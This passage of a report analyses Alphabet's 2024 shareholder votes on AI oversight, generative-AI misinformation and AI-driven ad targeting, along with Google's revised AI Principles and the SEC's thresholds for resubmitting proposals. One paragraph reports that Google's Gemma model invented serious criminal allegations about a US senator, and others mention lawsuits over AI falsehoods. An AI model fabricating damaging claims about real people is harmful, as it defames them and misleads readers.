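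The board's most specific evidence was Google's limits on advertisers. In the United States and Canada, advertisers offering jobs, housing or credit could not target or exclude people by gender, age, parental status, marital status or postcode. Google extended the rule to consumer finance in 2024. Separate policies barred ad personalisation based on race, religion, ethnicity, sexual orientation, national origin or disability.

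SHARE's objection that the first set of rules did not mention race was weak because, as SHARE acknowledged, the second set did. Its objection that the first set covered only four sectors was stronger, although tobacco was a poor example of an omitted sector because Google does not accept tobacco advertising. Neither side discussed the skew that an algorithm can introduce by itself. These rules do not address that skew, and an outside assessment would have been best placed to find it.

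The board also cited Google's annual Ads Safety Report and its rules for political advertisements. SHARE complained that the safety report left out which platforms had carried the bad advertisements and whether the advertisements had harmed anyone's rights. It challenged the political rules by citing an April 2024 investigation by the campaign groups Access Now and Global Witness, which found that YouTube had approved advertisements containing election disinformation before India's general election. The investigation was good evidence that a written policy can fail in practice, but it tested how Google reviews advertisements, not how Google chooses who sees them.

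Finally, the board said that Google had "progressed solutions" based on privacy-enhancing technologies, apparently referring to its project to replace third-party cookies. Less tracking would reduce one of the harms SHARE described, but not necessarily discrimination, since a system can treat groups differently using very little data. SHARE also noted that Google had to abandon one such replacement, FLoC, which grouped people by their browsing, after human rights and technology experts criticised it.

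### What Google did next

The board quoted Google's AI Principles in both replies. Google published them in June 2018, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage. The principles set seven objectives, such as avoiding unfair bias, and named four kinds of AI that Google would not pursue: technology likely to cause overall harm, weapons, surveillance that violated international norms, and technology "whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights".

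The board used that last pledge to reassure shareholders about advertising, but it was of little use there because it covered only a system's purpose. The purpose of targeted advertising is to sell things, so a system could discriminate without breaking the pledge. The board did not mention the objective on unfair bias, which was much closer to SHARE's concern.

On 4 February 2025, eight months after the vote, Google rewrote the principles and removed all four pledges. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, explained the change in a blog post. They wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology since 2018 and that countries were competing to lead in it. They argued that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments that shared democratic values should work together on AI that supported national security, among other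 goals.

The new principles still refer to human rights and unfair bias. Google now promises oversight and checks meant to keep its AI in line with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. This promise is broader than the old pledge because it is not limited to a technology's purpose, but weaker because it no longer names anything Google will refuse to build. In 2024, the board had cited the old pledge as a reason shareholders did not need a report, and management could withdraw that pledge without asking them.

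In July 2024, a month after the meeting, Google dropped its plan to remove third-party cookies from its Chrome browser and proposed to let users choose instead. In April 2025 it decided against adding a new prompt for that choice and left the existing settings in place. In October 2025 it retired most of the technologies meant to replace the cookies, including Topics, the successor to FLoC, because too few companies had adopted them.

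Alphabet does not appear to have published either report the proponents wanted. The nearest substitutes are the Digital Services Act assessments, which must also consider how a service selects advertisements. But Google prepares these itself, for Europe, and outside auditors then check Google's compliance with the Act.

Investors have since returned to the subject of proposal 12. ICCR (2026) lists a 2026 proposal from Vancity Investment Management, which asked for a third party to assess what more Google could do about false information. Arjuna had left that assessment to the board. Vancity also had newer evidence, as Google had withdrawn its Gemma model from a developer platform in October 2025 after a US senator said the model had invented serious criminal allegations about her.

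Arjuna had warned in 2024 that Section 230, the American law that shields websites from liability for what others post, probably would not protect Google for text its own models wrote. Vancity listed lawsuits in Delaware, Minnesota, Washington and Brazil over alleged AI falsehoods. The Washington case is a poor example, because the owner of *Rolling Stone* sued over Google's use of its journalism in AI summaries. A Brazilian court, however, had already ordered Google to pay damages for AI-generated misinformation, according to a news report that Vancity cited.

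## How shareholders voted and what the totals show

On 7 June 2024, shareholders re-elected all ten directors, approved the auditor and rejected all twelve shareholder proposals. Alphabet's *Form 8-K* (2024), a notice to the SEC dated 13 June, gives the official totals. The table shows the three AI proposals and, for comparison, proposal 9 on equal voting rights, which received the most support of the twelve.

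| Proposal | For | Against | Support rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9. Equal voting rights | 3,957,900,469 | 8,675,994,919 | 31.3% |
| 11. AI Principles and board oversight | 934,927,468 | 11,693,251,050 | 7.4% |
| 12. Misinformation from generative AI | 2,222,509,279 | 10,395,758,258 | 17.6% |
| 13. AI-driven targeted advertising | 2,342,253,100 | 10,275,882,466 | 18.6% |

The support rate is the number of votes for a proposal divided by all votes for and against it. Counting abstentions in the total would lower each of these rates by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

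Proposals 13 and 12 came second and third among the shareholder proposals, ahead of the proposals on lobbying (15.4%) and children's online safety (14.2%). Proposal 11 came sixth. Few of its supporters also voted against Roger Ferguson, the chair of the Audit and Compliance Committee, who won re-election with 98.8% of the vote and 146 million votes against him.

### Support outside the founders' holdings

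Alphabet doesn't publish vote results by share class or by holder, so anyone who wants to know how shareholders other than insiders voted has to estimate. They usually assume how insiders voted and subtract those votes from the totals.

The totals show that Larry Page and Sergey Brin almost certainly opposed all three AI proposals. Each held at least 3.63 billion votes, more than were cast in favour of any of the three, so neither can have voted his whole holding in favour. Both also took part, because shareholders cast 12.65 billion votes on each item, counting abstentions, and the most they could have cast without Brin, who held the smaller stake, was 10.91 billion.

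Together the founders had 7,525,251,880 votes. Subtracting these from the 10.40 billion votes against proposal 12 leaves 2.87 billion against and 2.22 billion in favour, so support among everyone else was about 44%. A broader calculation subtracts all 8,669,944,110 Class B votes.

| Proposal | As counted | Without the founders' votes | Without any Class B votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9. Equal voting rights | 31.3% | 77% | 99.8% |
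| 11. AI Principles and board oversight | 7.4% | 18% | 24% |
| 12. Misinformation from generative AI | 17.6% | 44% | 56% |
| 13. AI-driven targeted advertising | 18.6% | 46% | 59% |

The estimates of outside support in both columns are upper bounds, because they assume that every vote removed was a vote against. If some of those shares went unvoted, the calculation removes opposing votes that other shareholders cast. If some were voted in favour, the calculation counts those votes as outside support.

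The assumption that all Class B holders voted with the board is fairly safe for the founders. It is much less safe for the other Class B holders, who had 1.14 billion votes, and the result for proposal 9, on equal voting, suggests that it is wrong. If it were right, 99.8% of Class A votes would have supported the proposal, and only about 6 million out of nearly 4 billion would have sided with the board. It is more likely that some Class B holders did not vote or voted against the board.

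A fairly small error here would remove the outside majority for proposal 12. If Class B holders left about 500 million of those 1.14 billion votes uncast, outside support for proposal 12 would fall to 50%, and support for equal voting would fall to a more believable 89%. Outside support for proposal 13 would fall to 50% if they left about 740 million uncast.

Published estimates that exclude only insiders also fall short of a majority. Open MIC's *2024 Shareholder Votes Send Strong Message to Meta and Alphabet* (2024) puts independent support for proposal 12, which Open MIC co-filed, at 45.7%. That figure excludes the super-voting shares of the founders and a small group of other insiders. *Investor Views on AI Oversight* (Stewart and Meng, 2025), a study for the research firm Morningstar Sustainalytics, excludes founders, executives, directors and strategic investors. It puts support at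 19% for proposal 11, 46% for proposal 12 and 48% for proposal 13.

Most outside shareholders backed proposal 12 or 13 only if every Class B holder is counted as an insider who voted with the board. The evidence better supports outside backing of somewhat less than half, which is still a lot of opposition to a board's recommendation.

### Why proposal 11 did worse

Proposal 12 received 1.29 billion more votes than proposal 11, although both concerned AI. Glass Lewis' *Proxy Paper Alphabet Inc* (2025) shows that the proxy adviser favoured all three AI proposals in 2024, so its advice does not explain the gap.

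Advice from ISS, the other main proxy adviser, might explain it. A week before Alphabet's meeting, Meta's shareholders voted on a nearly identical misinformation proposal, which ISS recommended supporting, according to Open MIC's *Majority of Independent Shareholders Support More Disclosure, Accountability at META*. If ISS backed proposals 12 and 13 at Alphabet but not 11, the results would look much as they did. But its advice on the Alphabet proposals is apparently not public, so this is a guess.

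The largest index-fund managers held down support for all three of Alphabet's AI proposals. Stewart and Meng examined how 35 asset managers voted on 15 AI proposals at American companies, including these three. Vanguard and State Street supported none of the proposals they voted on. BlackRock supported one of the 15, so it supported at most one of Alphabet's.

Some investors published their reasons for opposing proposal 11, which closely follow the board's argument. BlackRock wrote that the company "already has policies in place to address these issues". Legal & General thought the existing board structure was adequate, and Schroders pointed to Alphabet's long experience of using AI. Stewart and Meng quote no reason from Vanguard or State Street for opposing it. Aberdeen voted in favour and argued, much as Trillium did, that the charter already listed the main risks, so adding AI would take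 little redrafting and would make accountability clearer.

The type of request probably affected support too. Four of the 15 proposals dealt with the board's role in AI. The proposals at Netflix and Warner Bros. Discovery asked for a report on how the company used and oversaw AI, and won 43% and 24%. Amazon's would have created a new board committee and won 11% of the independent vote, while Alphabet's would have changed a charter and won 19%. Although four cases are not many, investors seem more willing to ask a board for information than to tell it how to organise itself. That preference would explain why an investor might support proposals 12 and 13 and reject 11.

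The votes that investors announced in advance do little to explain the gap. The Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), an investor network, lists six investors that declared support for proposal 11, and PRI's *Report on Generative AI Misinformation/Disinformation Risks* lists the same six in favour of proposal 12. One of them, EdenTree, evidently reused its explanation for proposal 11, since it said that proposal 12 would codify oversight by the audit committee, which was the subject of proposal 11.

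### AI proposals at other companies

Stewart and Meng counted eleven AI proposals that went to a vote at eight American companies in the year to June 2024. Alphabet had the most, with three, while Meta had two and the others had one each. They left out Paramount, where few of the voting shares trade freely. Microsoft's shareholders also voted on three AI proposals in December 2024.

The table gives their figures for Alphabet and the five other large technology companies. "Independent support" is their estimate after removing insiders' votes.

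| Company | Subject | Support | Independent support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Misinformation from generative AI | 17% | 54% |
| Alphabet | AI-driven targeted advertising | 19% | 48% |
| Alphabet | Misinformation from generative AI | 18% | 46% |
| Meta | AI-driven targeted advertising | 14% | 46% |
| Netflix | Use and oversight of AI | 43% | 43% |
| Apple | Use of AI and ethical guidelines | 38% | 38% |
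| Microsoft | Misinformation from AI | 21% | 21% |
| Alphabet | Board oversight of AI | 7% | 19% |
| Amazon | Board committee on AI and human rights | 10% | 11% |

Alphabet's proposals won far less support on the official count than those at Apple and Netflix, mostly because of Alphabet's share structure. The Conference Board's *Proxy Voting Weekly Digest* (2024) makes the same point about Paramount, which also has two classes of stock. A proposal for a report on AI won 2% of the vote there and 43% at Netflix in the same week.

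After the adjustment, proposals 12 and 13 rank near the top. But the independent figures for Alphabet and Meta rest on assumptions about how insiders voted, while those for Apple, Microsoft and Netflix are essentially plain counts, so a gap of a few points between Alphabet and Netflix means little. Open MIC has also reported two figures for Meta's misinformation proposal, first 53.6% and later 56.3%.

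Similar misinformation proposals won about 46% of independent votes at Alphabet but only 21% at Microsoft in December 2023 and 19% a year later. That gap is too large to dismiss, and it shows that the subject alone did not determine how shareholders voted. They may have thought that Microsoft already disclosed more or had made fewer public mistakes.

Support also varied by region. The 20 American managers in Stewart and Meng's sample supported an average of 30% of the AI proposals, while the 15 European managers supported 77%. Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, was among the least supportive Europeans, backing 40% to 60% of the proposals. It voted for Microsoft's 2023 misinformation proposal, according to Open MIC. It voted against an AI data-sourcing proposal at another company, giving its standard explanation that it does not support proposals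 where a company appears to have no "significant gaps" in managing or reporting a risk.

### Earlier and later votes at Alphabet

Shareholders had pressed Alphabet on related subjects before generative AI became prominent. Trillium's *Alphabet, Inc* (2022), a proposal for more information about the company's algorithms, cited Google's 2020 dismissal of Timnit Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team. The table tracks such proposals from 2023 onward, using the totals in Alphabet's *2023 Annual Meeting of Stockholders*, Alphabet's *Form 8-K* (2025) and, for 2026, the vote analysis *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026). The rates exclude abstentions, so some differ slightly from published ones.

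| Subject | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board or committee oversight | 8.4% | 7.4% | – | 3.7% |
| Targeted advertising | 18.0% | 18.6% | 14.3% | – |
| Algorithm disclosures | 17.0% | – | – | – |
| Misinformation from generative AI | – | 17.6% | – | 9.3% |
| Data used for AI | – | – | 12.4% | 12.3% |
| Discrimination by generative AI | – | – | 0.5% | – |

Each row groups similar but not identical requests. The 2023 oversight proposal sought an independent review of the Audit and Compliance Committee rather than a change to its charter. The 2023 advertising proposal did not single out AI-driven targeting but won almost as much support as the 2024 version, so adding AI to the request made little difference.

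Support for the oversight and misinformation proposals roughly halved between 2024 and 2026. The founders' voting power rose only from 51.7% to 52.7%, so the decline must have come from other shareholders. Without the founders' votes, support fell from about 44% to 24% for the misinformation proposal and from 18% to between 9% and 10% for the oversight proposal. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* instead removes all Class B votes, a method it calls "conservative". This gives higher estimates of support for shareholder proposals, but the 2026 figures are still only 28.6% for misinformation and 11.5% for oversight.

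Support also fell for a report on children's online safety, from 14.2% in 2024 to 9.3% in 2025, so the decline was not limited to AI. Support for equal voting stayed near 31% every year from 2023 to 2026. Shareholders had apparently become less willing to support proposals on social harms, but no more content with the founders' control. This fits the wider retreat from environmental and social proposals that Stewart and Meng describe among American asset managers. The new risk committee may also have persuaded some investors that the oversight proposal was unnecessary, although the votes cannot show that.

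The National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative advocacy group, asked in 2025 for a report on the risks of improperly using outside data to build AI. The request closely follows the structure of Arjuna's proposal 12. It drew more support than other conservative proposals at Alphabet, which rarely reach 2%, and support barely changed when the group resubmitted it in 2026. In 2025, Glass Lewis recommended voting for this proposal and the advertising proposal, but opposed the one on discrimination by generative AI. Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet Rejects Studying AI Risk on Human Rights, Free Speech* (2025) names Inspire Investing among that year's proponents.

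A fourth AI proposal in 2025, on preloading AI apps in Android, came from the floor and received 342 votes for and 12.5 billion against. Alphabet had not included it in the proxy statement, so shareholders who voted by proxy could not support it.

In 2026 Norway's sovereign wealth fund publicly backed a proposal on governments' use of Google's cloud and AI technology, which won 6.0% of the vote. Fortune's *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight* (2026) reports that more than 40 investors managing $1.15 trillion also supported it. Those investors held only about $2.2 billion of Alphabet's shares, in a company valued at roughly $4.4 trillion.

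### Which proposals can return

A proposal that loses can come back the next year, but only if it won enough votes. Under the SEC's rule on shareholder proposals, a company may omit one on substantially the same subject as others it has put to a vote in the previous five calendar years. The latest vote must have taken place in the last three, and support must have been below:

- 5% if shareholders have voted on the subject once;
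- 15% if they have voted on it twice;
- 25% if they have voted on it three times or more.

A company can ask to leave out a proposal if its subject got less than 5% support after one previous vote, or less than 15% in the latest of two, counting only votes for and against. Shareholders have voted twice on the subject of the AI data proposal, and the latest result was 12.3%, so Alphabet could ask to leave it out. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* misstates the thresholds as 5% after one year and 15% after three, and concludes that the proposal can return in 2027.

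Alphabet could probably omit the other proposals too. The misinformation proposal received 9.3% on its second vote, and the proposal on board oversight of AI received 3.7%, below even the lowest threshold. The targeted advertising proposal received 14.3% on its third vote in 2025, when it needed 25%. It was not on the 2026 ballot, perhaps because of that threshold, and SHARE filed the board oversight proposal instead. A proponent could still argue that a new version concerns a different subject, and Alphabet does not have to exclude a proposal that falls below the threshold.

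These thresholds are much harder to meet at Alphabet than at a company with one class of shares, because the founders' votes count in the total. At the 2024 turnout, with both founders opposed, a proposal needed about 12% of the other votes to reach 5%, 37% to reach 15% and 62% to reach 25%. Equal voting is the only subject discussed here that has reached the 25% threshold.
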